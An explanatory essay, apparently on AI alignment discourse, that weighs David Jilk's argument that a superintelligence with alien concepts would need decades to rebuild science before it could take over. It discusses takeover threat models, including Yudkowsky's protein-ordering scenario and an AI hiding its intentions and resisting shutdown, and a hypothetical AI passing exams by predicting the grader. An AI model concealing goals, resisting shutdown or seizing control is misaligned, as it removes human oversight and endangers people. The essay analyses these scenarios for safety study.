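# Would a superintelligence with alien concepts have to rebuild science slowly, and would that delay a takeover?

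## The argument that alien concepts would mean slow science

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some people who write about the risks of building one expect it to represent the world in concepts that have no human counterpart. They usually consider this a problem for alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It is hard to see how anyone could do that with a machine that cannot represent those goals.

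David Jilk, a researcher at the company eCortex, accepts the same premise but argues that a machine that cannot grasp human concepts could not read human books or equations either. It would have to work out physics, chemistry and engineering again by observing the world, which might take decades or centuries, and people could unplug it in the meantime. He laid the groundwork in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, a 2017 paper in *Informatica*, and stated the argument more bluntly in a 2024 online comment.

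If alien concepts make an AI impossible to align but also keep it harmless for a century, the most pessimistic picture of AI includes a very long warning period. If they delay the AI only a little, the pessimists' case is no weaker. Other forecasters expect science to speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

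### Concepts that translate and concepts that do not

An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts and categories it uses to represent the world. A cook looking at a kitchen shelf sees dressings, spices and things for baking, while a chemist sees acids, alkalis and sugars. Their ontologies differ, but they can still talk about the shelf, because "the acid in the tall bottle" picks out the vinegar for both of them. An ontology is *human-compatible* if human concepts translate into it accurately and at a length the agent can handle. Length matters as much as accuracy. A list of the position and motion of every molecule in a house would in some sense contain the fact that a birthday party is going on there, but an agent that had to spell out "birthday party" that way would have no use for the phrase.

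Two ontologies are *incommensurable* when there is no usable way to translate between them. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied this term from geometry to scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the reverse in Copernicus's.

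Kuhn's sense of incommensurability is weaker than the one at issue. He repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable, and he came upon the idea by overcoming such a gap himself. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he found passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he realised that the word for "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. Jilk's argument requires a gap that this kind of rereading could not close.

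How likely such gaps are depends on how strongly the world pushes learners towards the same ideas. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that very different learners of the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. Temperature is a good candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use it as an example in *Natural Latents*. It has two relevant properties in a gas at equilibrium. Any one portion of the gas is enough to reveal the temperature, and once an observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one corner carry no further information about the molecules in another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these properties determine when translation is guaranteed between two agents that make the same predictions, if each agent's concepts fully account for how the parts of a system are related. One agent can be certain that its concept is recoverable from the other's, whatever those are,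 if and only if the concept has both properties.

That theorem covers only what can be guaranteed, and many useful concepts may fall outside it. Wentworth and Lorell are fairly optimistic about what happens in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing it. Neural networks of different designs appear to converge on similar internal representations, and researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that shared concepts are the default, at least to a large extent.

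### Takeoff and takeover

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Jilk uses "slow takeoff" in the sense of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Usage has since shifted, and the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

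Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He expected the difficulty to be low partly because civilisation has already written down so much. A capable AI might become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. If Jilk is right, an AI with alien concepts would not benefit from this material.

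A *takeover* means AI gaining control of the world against human wishes, so that people can no longer shut it down or undo the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, AI systems in early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and experts disagreed about how likely it was.

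### Yudkowsky's claim and Wentworth's worst case

The best-known statement of the alien-concepts view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists more than forty reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he argues that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts humans use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". As an example, he wrote that nobody could read the thoughts of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, partly because they took the form of huge tables of numbers, and partly because whatever lay behind the numbers would probably not translate well into human thinking. MIRI's revised version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, keeps the item unchanged, although Yudkowsky had expressed a milder view in an online comment in 2024.

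Yudkowsky did not infer that an AI with alien concepts would be slow. The MIRI version also contains his usual illustration of how such an AI might win. The AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory. An AI that can do this knows what a firm is, how to word an order, and roughly what would persuade a stranger. The list therefore describes an AI with both alien concepts and an excellent working knowledge of human affairs, and Jilk denies that anything could have both.

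His comment was a reply to a post by John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who wrote *Natural Latents* with David Lorell. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for a single belief that, if changed, would bring his expectations about AI close to Yudkowsky's. His best guess was the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Yudkowsky basically rejects. Wentworth then considered the extreme case in which the hypothesis fails completely and nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the AI's ontology at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system.

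If an AI's concepts are alien, Wentworth thinks almost every hope of aligning it fails. Nobody could give it human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because the meanings of the words would have no faithful counterpart inside it. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own notion of "humans", and would replace the real ones with something that fitted the notion and took fewer resources. Attempts to read its thoughts would yield loose correlations at best. Wentworth allows one exception, corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. That concept might be simple enough for even a very alien mind to share. He would find a 99 percent probability of doom reasonable if AI concepts were this alien, and he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about them at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

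The alien AI in Wentworth's post is clever enough to see that its goals and human goals must eventually diverge, so it has a reason to hide its intentions until it can win. Hiding them requires a good model of what humans would do if they found out. Wentworth also calls the extreme case an oversimplification. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a translation to exist but be long, so anyone trying to instil a human goal would need very high precision. Jilk addressed the extreme case, but a superintelligence might still be able to work out a long translation and then read human books.

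### The faculty that human knowledge requires

In a comment under Wentworth's post, Jilk accepts that alignment is impossible, or perhaps meaningless, for an agent whose ontology is thoroughly incommensurable with ours. But he argues that if such an agent cannot understand what people want, it cannot understand what they have accomplished either. It will not learn about electrons from a textbook, and it will not follow the equations because nothing in its theories or observations corresponds to the symbols. In his view, it also cannot manipulate people, whom it knows only from watching them, and it does not know that humans are a threat or what a threat is.

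Jilk gives the reasoning for this in the 2017 paper, where he argues that using human knowledge takes a *conceptual-linguistic faculty*, the ability to tie words to rich, graded experience of the world and to reason with both. In his example, someone walking down a street sees a building. The sight weakly calls up the word "building" and more strongly the word "bank". "Bank" leads to "mortgage" and "money", or to the smell of an old marble lobby and then to the word "echo". The walker may end up thinking that the next mortgage payment needs a transfer, or picturing the steps of logging in to make one. Words and experience call each other up, always by degrees and depending on context. People can also set most of the experience aside and treat the words as bare symbols, as in formal logic.

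He thought in 2017 that no AI had this faculty. Programs built on hand-written facts and rules had symbols that referred to nothing outside the program. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, had produced rich perception, but in his view its symbols were limited and did not interact. He wrote before the large language models behind current AI, so we can't use his assessment to judge what machines can do now. His general claim about what a reader needs in order to understand human knowledge could still be true.

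Jilk imagines giving an AI all the equations of known physics, with a thorough explanation, to show that putting human knowledge into another form does not remove the need for the faculty. The speed of light appears throughout the equations, so the AI must know what light is. One can point to the sun, lightning, fire and reflections, but the AI has to generalise beyond those examples. It has to represent the instruments that produce light and measure its speed, recognise their parts under noise and variation, and simulate how they work. It must also connect each word of the explanation to something in the world. The existing literature on light varies enormously in precision and includes a good deal of poetry, which the AI must distinguish from the optics. If someone typed in the speed of light by hand, the same difficulty would arise with the next concept and each one after it.

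He argues that machines and tools are no easier to learn from than texts. An object's purpose is rarely clear from the object alone, so learning to use one requires a demonstration or a manual, and working out how somebody built it requires reconstructing the designer's concepts. Inventors also gain a lot from knowing that a thing can be done, but an AI that cannot make sense of what it sees people doing would lack even that knowledge.

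### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

Jilk makes this argument to support a claim about the *intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining series in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. He compares it to a nuclear weapon, whose designers had to make the chain reaction sustain itself and keep it from blowing the material apart too early. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion must meet two similar conditions. It must be self-sustaining, meaning that each system aims to build a more intelligent successor and can do so without human help. It must also resist premature termination, meaning that each system can prevent humans or other AIs from interrupting the work.

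He argues that an AI without the faculty would fail to sustain itself, because it would need to recreate a substantial fraction of human knowledge before it could build anything better than itself. Making faster computer chips, from today's starting point, requires a deep theoretical grasp of quantum mechanics and long practical experience with materials and manufacturing. Before any of that, the AI would have to learn how objects move, make tools for handling and measuring them, and find, mine and refine minerals. It would not know in advance that it needed to do these things, so it would proceed by trial and error. Simulated worlds would not help much, since they leave out most of reality's complexity and skills learned in them tend to transfer badly.

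An AI might instead improve only its own software, which would require no knowledge of the outside world. Jilk replies that a process confined to a computer cannot expand its own hardware or have effects worth worrying about. With internet access, it could spread to machines it found there and do devastating damage, though he thinks the damage would not threaten humanity's existence.

An AI with alien concepts fails to resist termination because it does not understand its opponents. To keep people from shutting it down, it must predict what they will try at least as well as other people could, and their plans rest on human concepts. Watching their behaviour is a poor substitute for understanding those concepts, because people can act to mislead. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies took care to hide that they had broken the German Enigma code.

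Jilk estimates that humans took about 100,000 years to get from having the necessary mental abilities to being on the brink of building AI. He grants that a machine with a drive to learn would surely be quicker, but doesn't estimate by how much. It would have to be 1,000 times as fast as humanity to rebuild science in a century, and 10,000 times as fast to do it in a decade. He offers no argument for either ratio. The paper says only that the period would be considerably longer than what people typically mean by a slow takeoff. The 2024 comment suggests decades or centuries, with question marks, and presents this as an argument for a slow takeoff. Neither estimate comes from a calculation, and the later one is more modest.

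Jilk also acknowledges a gap in the argument. Reality might have some structure that would let an AI of just the right design take a very large shortcut to the knowledge it needs. He cannot entirely rule this out, but he thinks it unlikely, because there is no evidence of such a shortcut and because it would require both a speculative assumption about the world and extraordinary luck in the design. An AI that did find one would have skipped much of what humans know, and humans could exploit its ignorance to shut it down.

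### The four premises

Put together, the paper and the comment give an argument with four premises:

1. Alien concepts shut the agent out of human knowledge.
2. The agent must then rebuild science from observation.
3. Observation and experiment cannot run at the speed of computation.
4. A takeover needs the rebuilt knowledge.

Jilk concludes from these four premises that an agent with alien concepts would need decades or centuries to become a threat. His conclusion depends on all of them. An AI that could decode a physics textbook would not have to rebuild science, and one that could take over with what it already knows would have no reason to wait.

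He defends premise 1 at the greatest length but passes quickly over one step. The paper is about an AI that lacks a faculty for joining words to experience, whereas the comment is about an agent with an incommensurable ontology, which might have a working faculty of that kind but different concepts. The two cases are equivalent only if such an agent could never learn a foreign set of concepts.

Premise 2 leaves open how much observation the agent would need, and estimates differ widely. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence might be considering general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple.

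Premise 3 describes what can be called the *empirical bottleneck*. Observation, building and experiment take time, which limits the pace of science however fast the thinking is. Some of that time is *serial time*, taken by steps that must happen one after another. A plant breeder who wants to cross the best of this year's seedlings has to wait for them to flower, and sowing more fields does not make them flower sooner. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* cites as a critic of fast takeoff, likewise thinks that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. Jilk gives little argument for this premise. Even if it is true, it does not establish his conclusion by itself, because "slower than computation" could mean a delay of three weeks or three centuries.

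In the paper, premise 4 is that the AI needs science to build its successors and an understanding of people to keep them from interfering. In the comment, it is that the AI needs enough of both to stop someone from shutting it down.

### If the concepts are not alien

In the same comment, Jilk considers an AI that has some grasp of human concepts. He says it could probably extend that grasp until it understood human science, but that it could then understand human values too, since an agent that understands one is likely to understand the other. If so, a pessimist cannot claim both that an AI will be too alien to grasp what people care about and that it will know enough of their physics to overpower them soon. However, an AI might acquire concepts such as electrons without acquiring concepts such as fairness, and Jilk's argument would not apply to it.

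Jilk says in the comment that an AI which understands human values will not necessarily share them. The paper similarly ends with "some comfort" but no guarantee. It argues that a superintelligence in an intelligence explosion would be able to question its own purposes, but acknowledges that the superintelligence might ignore its conclusions.

Jilk holds that any AI capable of sustaining an intelligence explosion must have a faculty substantially like the human one, at least as one module among others, so he is not predicting that AI will have alien concepts. He claims only that an alien mind could not use what humans have already learned, not that it could never understand the world or act in it. He excludes dangers from AI that have nothing to do with superintelligence, such as autonomous weapons, and also superintelligence that humans build directly, with no chain of self-improving machines.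 The comment does not exclude this last case. It is about any agent with an incommensurable ontology, including one that starts out superintelligent and so has no need to build successors before working out how to stay switched on.

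## Would different concepts stop an agent from using human books?

Jilk's first premise is that alien concepts would shut an agent out of human knowledge. They would do so only if the agent was also unable to learn what the human concepts are. A botanist, for example, knows that a banana is a berry and a strawberry is not, but if someone sends her out for berries, she still comes back with strawberries, because she knows the everyday classification as well as her own.

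### Three sizes of gap

The botanist's situation is a *learnable gap*, in which the agent's concepts differ from human ones but it can build a translation and hold it in memory. In an *oversized gap*, a translation exists but is too long for the agent to hold. In a *total gap*, no translation exists. Jilk's argument works only if the gap is oversized or total, because an agent with a learnable gap could work out the translation and then read human physics.

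The extreme case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* could involve either a very large gap between human and AI concepts or a total one, but in both cases Wentworth requires a translation to be faithful and robust. Alignment needs that standard because a powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of a human goal could do enormous harm, but a reader can learn from a book with a less accurate translation. A student who pictures the electron as a tiny ball circling the nucleus has a false concept, but she can use it to wire a working circuit, and she finds out where it fails when a prediction goes wrong. An agent could therefore be impossible to align and still follow a textbook well enough to benefit from it. Jilk treats the standard for alignment and the standard for learning from a book as the same.

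A total gap is also hard to square with a general-purpose computer. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest description of some idea x in the terms a human brain uses, and A(x) the length of the shortest description in the agent's own terms. If the agent can run any program, and if a program could in principle do what a brain does, then a standard theorem about description lengths gives

A(x) ≤ H(x) + c

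where c is the same for every idea. It is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the agent run human-style descriptions. An emulator for an old games console works this way. Once someone has written it, a laptop can play every game ever made for the console, and nobody has to translate the games one by one.

So the gap could be oversized only if c were larger than the agent's memory, and there are rough limits on how large c can be. A child builds the human ontology from a genome, the machinery of a cell and some years of experience, and the genome's three billion or so base pairs come to less than a gigabyte. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, which would take a few hundred terabytes to store at a few bytes each. A superintelligence would probably have more spare memory than that. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It gives no method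 for finding one and no limit on how long one takes to run, so an agent might have enough memory for human concepts and still never find them.

### An agent that simulates people

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, asked why this would be difficult. He pointed out that language models can already communicate with people and reason about them to some extent, and said a smarter system should be better at moving between ontologies.

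Wentworth answered with a toy example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic ingredients of modern particle physics. Its model includes people, since it simulates every particle in them, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. Translating a human instruction for this AI would require specifying the instruction in terms of quantum fields.

Gooen thought that such an AI would still have to adopt human concepts when it talked to people or took a school physics exam, much as a physicist with a graduate degree can answer a mechanics question without using relativity. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that it could do without them. It could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the one with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answers the grader would mark as correct,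 which might work better than thinking about what the questions meant. Gooen asked whether such a capable agent would really be unable to work out human concepts. Wentworth said that it might be able to, but would gain nothing by using them because its simulator already predicted everything better.

Gooen then asked why this mattered if the AI did just as well without the concepts. Wentworth replied that it mattered for alignment, because someone who told the AI to optimise a company would find that it had a very different notion of "company" in unfamiliar situations. Gooen thought the AI could avoid this problem by predicting what a person would say if asked whether something counted as the company.

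Neither side of this exchange supports Jilk's argument. If Gooen is right, the agent learns to translate human concepts into its own and reads the books. If Wentworth's devil's advocate is right, the agent never uses a human concept but still predicts people better than they predict each other, and so it can predict any plan they make to unplug it.

"Electron" is one of the easier words for this agent, because quantum field theory has a field for the electron. The agent only has to connect that field to the printed word. It could simulate a physicist at a detector, send electrons through in one run and some other particle in the next, and see which word she writes down each time. The same method would work for "capacitor". The agent would already need to know fundamental physics to run the simulation, so it would not need the textbook for that.

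Nobody could build this agent as described. An exact description of n interacting quantum particles with two possible states each takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wentworth does not expect a real AI to work this way either. A real AI has to summarise, and its summaries of people must keep whatever determines what they say and write. "She thinks the shop is shut" is a six-word summary of this kind. There may be better summaries that no human has thought of, but an AI whose summaries left out what physicists mean by "electron" would predict physicists badly. Yudkowsky, whose view of AI concepts started the discussion, wrote in it that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.

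### What a system learns by predicting text

GPT-3, Yudkowsky's example of an alien mind, learned from human writing. During training, such a model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next word.

Suppose the passage is a worked problem about an electron that starts from rest and crosses a gap of 100 volts. Its final speed, 5.9 million metres per second, follows from eV = ½mv², where e is its charge, V the voltage and m its mass. A model that can only guess the digits 5 and 9 gives them a probability of 1 in 100, for a penalty of 6.6 bits, while one that can do the calculation might give them 98 percent, for a penalty of 0.03 bits. Human writing contains an enormous number of places where the next word depends on a human concept. A system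 that can't track the concept predicts worse at each one, and training pushes it towards whatever internal machinery predicts better.

Training on text constrains an AI's output, so its internal concepts can be very strange as long as it has some way to get from them to the right words. One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, argued that if the quantum-field AI learned by predicting text, reading words off its simulations would be the skill it had practised most. It is therefore natural to expect this kind of training to produce alien concepts together with a good translation. Jilk leaves room for this, since he accepts that the human-like faculty could be one module among others, although he adds that it would have to be active all the time.

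He would object that a text predictor ties words only to other words. Someone who memorised a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese would know a lot about which words go together but not what any of them refers to. He makes the same complaint about equations in his thought experiment about the speed of light. He also thinks that minds construct categories rather than finding them in the world, and that human categories are not the only possible set.

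But he accepts that human words refer to genuine clusters of features in the world, and a learner with a camera could find those clusters. Experiments suggest that attaching the words to them takes little contact with the world. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 result in which Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model without changing either one. They used a single linear map, the simplest kind of conversion between two lists of numbers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues went further in 2025. With small connecting layers and a limited number of captioned pictures, they beat CLIP, a model that learned pictures and captions together from the start. Most of the structure must have been in both models before anyone connected them.

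These systems recognise pictures, which is only part of what Jilk means by grounding. A learner that can connect words with photographs has enough to start following the instructions in a manual, though it won't have learned to use instruments from that alone.

### Decoding without a dictionary

People have read unknown scripts with much less material than an AI would have. The easy cases come with a bilingual text. The Rosetta Stone, found in 1799, has the same decree in Greek and two Egyptian scripts. Jean-François Champollion, who also knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, published the key to hieroglyphs in 1822.

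Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, was deciphered without a bilingual text. It has about 90 signs for sounds, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with a sign for each word, so scholars concluded that the signs stood for syllables. In the 1940s Alice Kober noticed groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as the forms of a Latin noun do. The signs where the words began to differ probably shared a consonant or a vowel. Michael Ventris extended this into a grid of signs that shared sounds, though he did not yet know what the sounds were. In 1952 he guessed that some words found only on the Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns. The names gave him the sounds of a few signs, and he used the grid to work out others. The language turned out to be an early form of Greek. A tablet that nobody had used in the decipherment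 later confirmed the result, because the word that spelled "tripod" under Ventris's system stood next to a drawing of one.

Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can sound out much of it, but they still can't understand it. Only several thousand signs of text survive, and the language has no known relative.

An agent reading the internet would have trillions of words to work with, but it might lack background knowledge that the scholars had, since Ventris already knew Greek and what a town was. Scientific writing partly makes up for this because it is full of things that do not depend on language. The agent could work out the numerals from page numbers. A table of the visible lines in hydrogen's spectrum lists wavelengths of 656.3, 486.1 and 434.0 nanometres. The first is 1.350 times the second and 1.512 times the third. Those ratios are the same in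 every unit, and any agent that has split the light of a hydrogen lamp or a suitable star will have seen them. It could then guess what the table was about and use that guess to start working out the meaning of "hydrogen", "wavelength" and the formula printed underneath. Contrary to what Jilk expects, some of the symbols would correspond to something the agent had already measured.

Machines can also learn to translate using only the structure of the material. Language models can convert texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' lists for the same sentence have nothing visibly in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that translates one model's lists into another's without ever being given the same text in both.

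Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec embeddings of a million short passages from the first model and of a million different passages from the second. Vec2vec trains a translator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. Since a translator could pass this test while scrambling the meanings, the training adds further conditions. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back must end up close to where it began, and translation must preserve the passages' relations to one another. When the researchers removed any one of the main components, accuracy fell to zero.

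Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages by checking whether the translated list was closer to the right target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, it was right between 82 and 100 percent of the time. An older matching method got almost none right, even though it knew the candidates. As judged by another language model, they could also use the translated lists alone to recover some information about the content of 80 percent of a small set of company emails, for the best pairs of models.

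The method needs a lot of material. Accuracy was 1 percent with 10,000 passages from one of the two models, 81 percent with 50,000, and 92 percent with a million. There may be too little Linear A text to reach a similar threshold. Accuracy also fell when the texts were unlike those in training. On medical records, it ranged from 1 to 60 percent for models with different underlying networks. For translation to and from CLIP, which had learned partly from pictures, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent.

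All the models in these experiments had learned from human text, and Jha and colleagues conjecture a universal structure only for networks that share a type of data and a training objective. If an agent's concepts came from watching the world, decoding human books would be more like matching a vision model's representations to a language model's. Schnaus and colleagues tried this in 2025, matching pictures to words without any examples of which went together. Koepke and colleagues note that those experiments used only about a hundred categories at a time and that such results do not scale to realistic data. So far, decoding without matched examples works well when the two systems are similar but poorly when they are not, and a handful of examples makes a large difference.

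### Whether separate learners end up with similar concepts

Translation is easier if the two sides already organise the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that this similarity is growing. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from pictures or text.

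The paper's main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, the test took the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many items appeared in both sets. For one such pair of models, the average overlap was 1.35 out of ten, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Better language models overlapped more with the vision model.

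Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models fell from 1.35 to 0.08 out of ten when the collection held 15 million items. In a small collection, two models can agree on a neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large one, a vision model given a photograph of a car finds other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model given the caption finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of between 3.5 and 6.2 out of ten in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable only when the comparison used the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection.

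Pictures and text therefore seem to share broad categories but differ in the detail. Koepke and colleagues compared models on a standard set of labelled photographs. On a measure dominated by coarse structure, a vision model and a language model agreed 83 to 92 percent as much as two vision models did. On a measure that compared the full ordering of similarities, they agreed only 51 to 58 percent as much. Longer captions improved agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and hardly at all after that, so missing description cannot fully explain the gap.

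In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that network size and the habit of reporting the best match among many layers both inflate similarity scores. After correcting for this, they found little evidence that whole maps were converging, but they still found agreement about neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises their result as models increasingly agreeing on which items are close together but not on how close. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of roughly a thousand is still a coarse test.

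Critics and defenders also disagree about whether language models become more like vision models as they improve. Among 55 language models, Koepke and colleagues found that recent ones no longer moved closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose. Herbst and colleagues think poor captions hide part of the effect. They compared 21 language models with a vision model, using detailed captions written by people. The correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with the vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 using the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

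These numbers measure how similar the layouts of two maps are, but a system can evidently translate between maps with quite different layouts. Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models overlapped by more than three neighbours out of ten on well-captioned pictures. The picture and text halves of CLIP, which is built to match pictures with captions, overlap less than that. So the failure of the strong Platonic hypothesis, if it has failed, gives Jilk's argument little support. He would need evidence that translation fails even when the learner can see examples.

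A better objection to using this evidence against Jilk is that every model in these studies learned from photographs people chose to take or sentences people chose to write, so some of the agreement may come from human habits rather than from the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also finds that the training procedure and the objective determine what separately trained models reliably share. A superintelligence developed from today's methods would also learn from human data. Jilk's premise is more plausible for a system that had learned only from instruments such as particle detectors and radio telescopes, but nobody has built one and tested whether it could use human books.

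### Kuhn and Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Jilk's comment echoes the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of incommensurable theories, but Kuhn later distinguished translating a language from learning it. In the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. No modern word means "phlogiston", and a translator who substitutes a different modern phrase in each sentence loses the connections that made the theory coherent. A historian can still learn the old vocabulary without translating it, by learning several terms together as the chemists did, and can then say what they would have expected to happen in a given experiment. An agent could do the same with human physics, so it could read the books even if it couldn't translate them, in Kuhn's sense, into its own concepts.

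Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* applies Kuhn's ideas to AI and raises the opposite concern, that people may struggle to keep up with AI systems' science. New scientific frameworks used to take generations to become established, but AI systems might go through such changes in years or months.

Donald Davidson went further than Kuhn. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. To claim that creatures have such concepts, and aren't just making noises, is to claim that their sentences fit the world, which simply means that the sentences are true. The creatures would then have truths that nobody could translate. But Davidson thought we can't understand truth apart from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he explained truth in a language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if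 and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the sentence quoted in the first. We couldn't write such a statement for a sentence that nobody can translate.

He also argued that to interpret a stranger, one has to assume that most of her beliefs about her surroundings are true, and then match her sentences to the circumstances in which she says them. A difference in concepts shows up only where this matching fails while the two people agree about everything else. An agent with true beliefs about stones, metals and light would therefore share enough with people to start interpreting them.

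If Davidson is right, a total gap is impossible for anything that has beliefs. His argument still allows a very large one, because it puts no limit on how long or laborious a translation might be. Many philosophers also reject the argument. Thomas Nagel objected that it confuses what exists with what we could recognise. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand much of what adults know, and if they were the only people around, they might conclude that there was nothing more to understand. Similarly, there could be beings who understand things that we cannot. Nagel's example makes concepts beyond human reach seem possible, but the adults in it have no trouble understanding the nine-year-olds. A superintelligence that stood in that relation to people could understand human books, though people could not understand its books.

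## Could an agent understand human science but not human values?

Jilk expects an AI with some grasp of human concepts to learn human values the same way it learns human science. An AI that learned only the science could read physics quickly and still have concepts of value too alien for alignment.

Yudkowsky described something close to this in a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones when they are used only to predict the natural world, as "electron" is. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things are good for, and the least in concepts that involve facts about the AI's own workings.

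Yudkowsky's example of a concept that depends on the thinker is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof, and he suspects that an AI might lack the concept because it has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them. He allows that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. But he thinks human values and corrigibility depend heavily on the thinker, so he would expect an AI to share our physics long before our ethics.

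### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky asks whether a concept's boundary depends, at some step, on the thinker's internals or only on the environment. A concept can be written as f(x, t), where x is the thing to classify and t stands for the relevant facts about whoever is classifying it. Changing t makes no difference to what counts as an electron, but it greatly changes what counts as appealing, since rotting meat appeals to a vulture. Yudkowsky thinks most people overlook this dependence and treat the boundary as a feature of the world.

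When Eli Tyre, another commenter, asked for examples, someone classed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as dependent concepts, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as independent ones. Martin Randall objected to "marriage". After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, he said, a priest might hold that a couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had. He and the priest give different weight to religion, law and custom. An outsider could keep two concepts, one for each set of rules, and predict both answers without having any opinion about marriage.

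The same approach works for concepts that clearly depend on the thinker. Let h be the relevant facts about human minds. Whether people find x easy to understand is then f(x, h), which is an ordinary fact about the world for the AI, because people are part of its environment. Ebenezer Dukakis similarly thought he could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy, values and considers ethical without using the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself.

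Tyre asked whether human values are dependent in Yudkowsky's sense, given that one can describe from the outside what an animal species values. The reply was that people care a great deal about their own states, such as happiness and pain, and about having some control over their own futures. A robot that only wants less blue in the universe has no such concerns. This is a good description of what human values are about, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't describe them.

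An outsider would still have to learn h. People start with most of it, because each of them has a human mind to consult. Another commenter pointed out that awe and laughter are complicated products of evolution, natural only relative to the design of a human mind, and that an AI has no built-in machinery for modelling people. It would have to learn from evidence what a human child partly inherits. The earlier estimate of a few hundred terabytes for an adult brain suggests that h would fit in a superintelligence's memory, but the AI would have to learn far more to understand "awe" than to understand "electron".

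Some human science requires part of h. A safe dose of a drug depends on which harms people mind, and a comfortable grip depends on hands and nerves. Physics and most of chemistry require very little of it, so an AI could make a lot of progress in those subjects while knowing almost nothing about what people want. The link Jilk draws between science and values is weakest there.

### Predicting people

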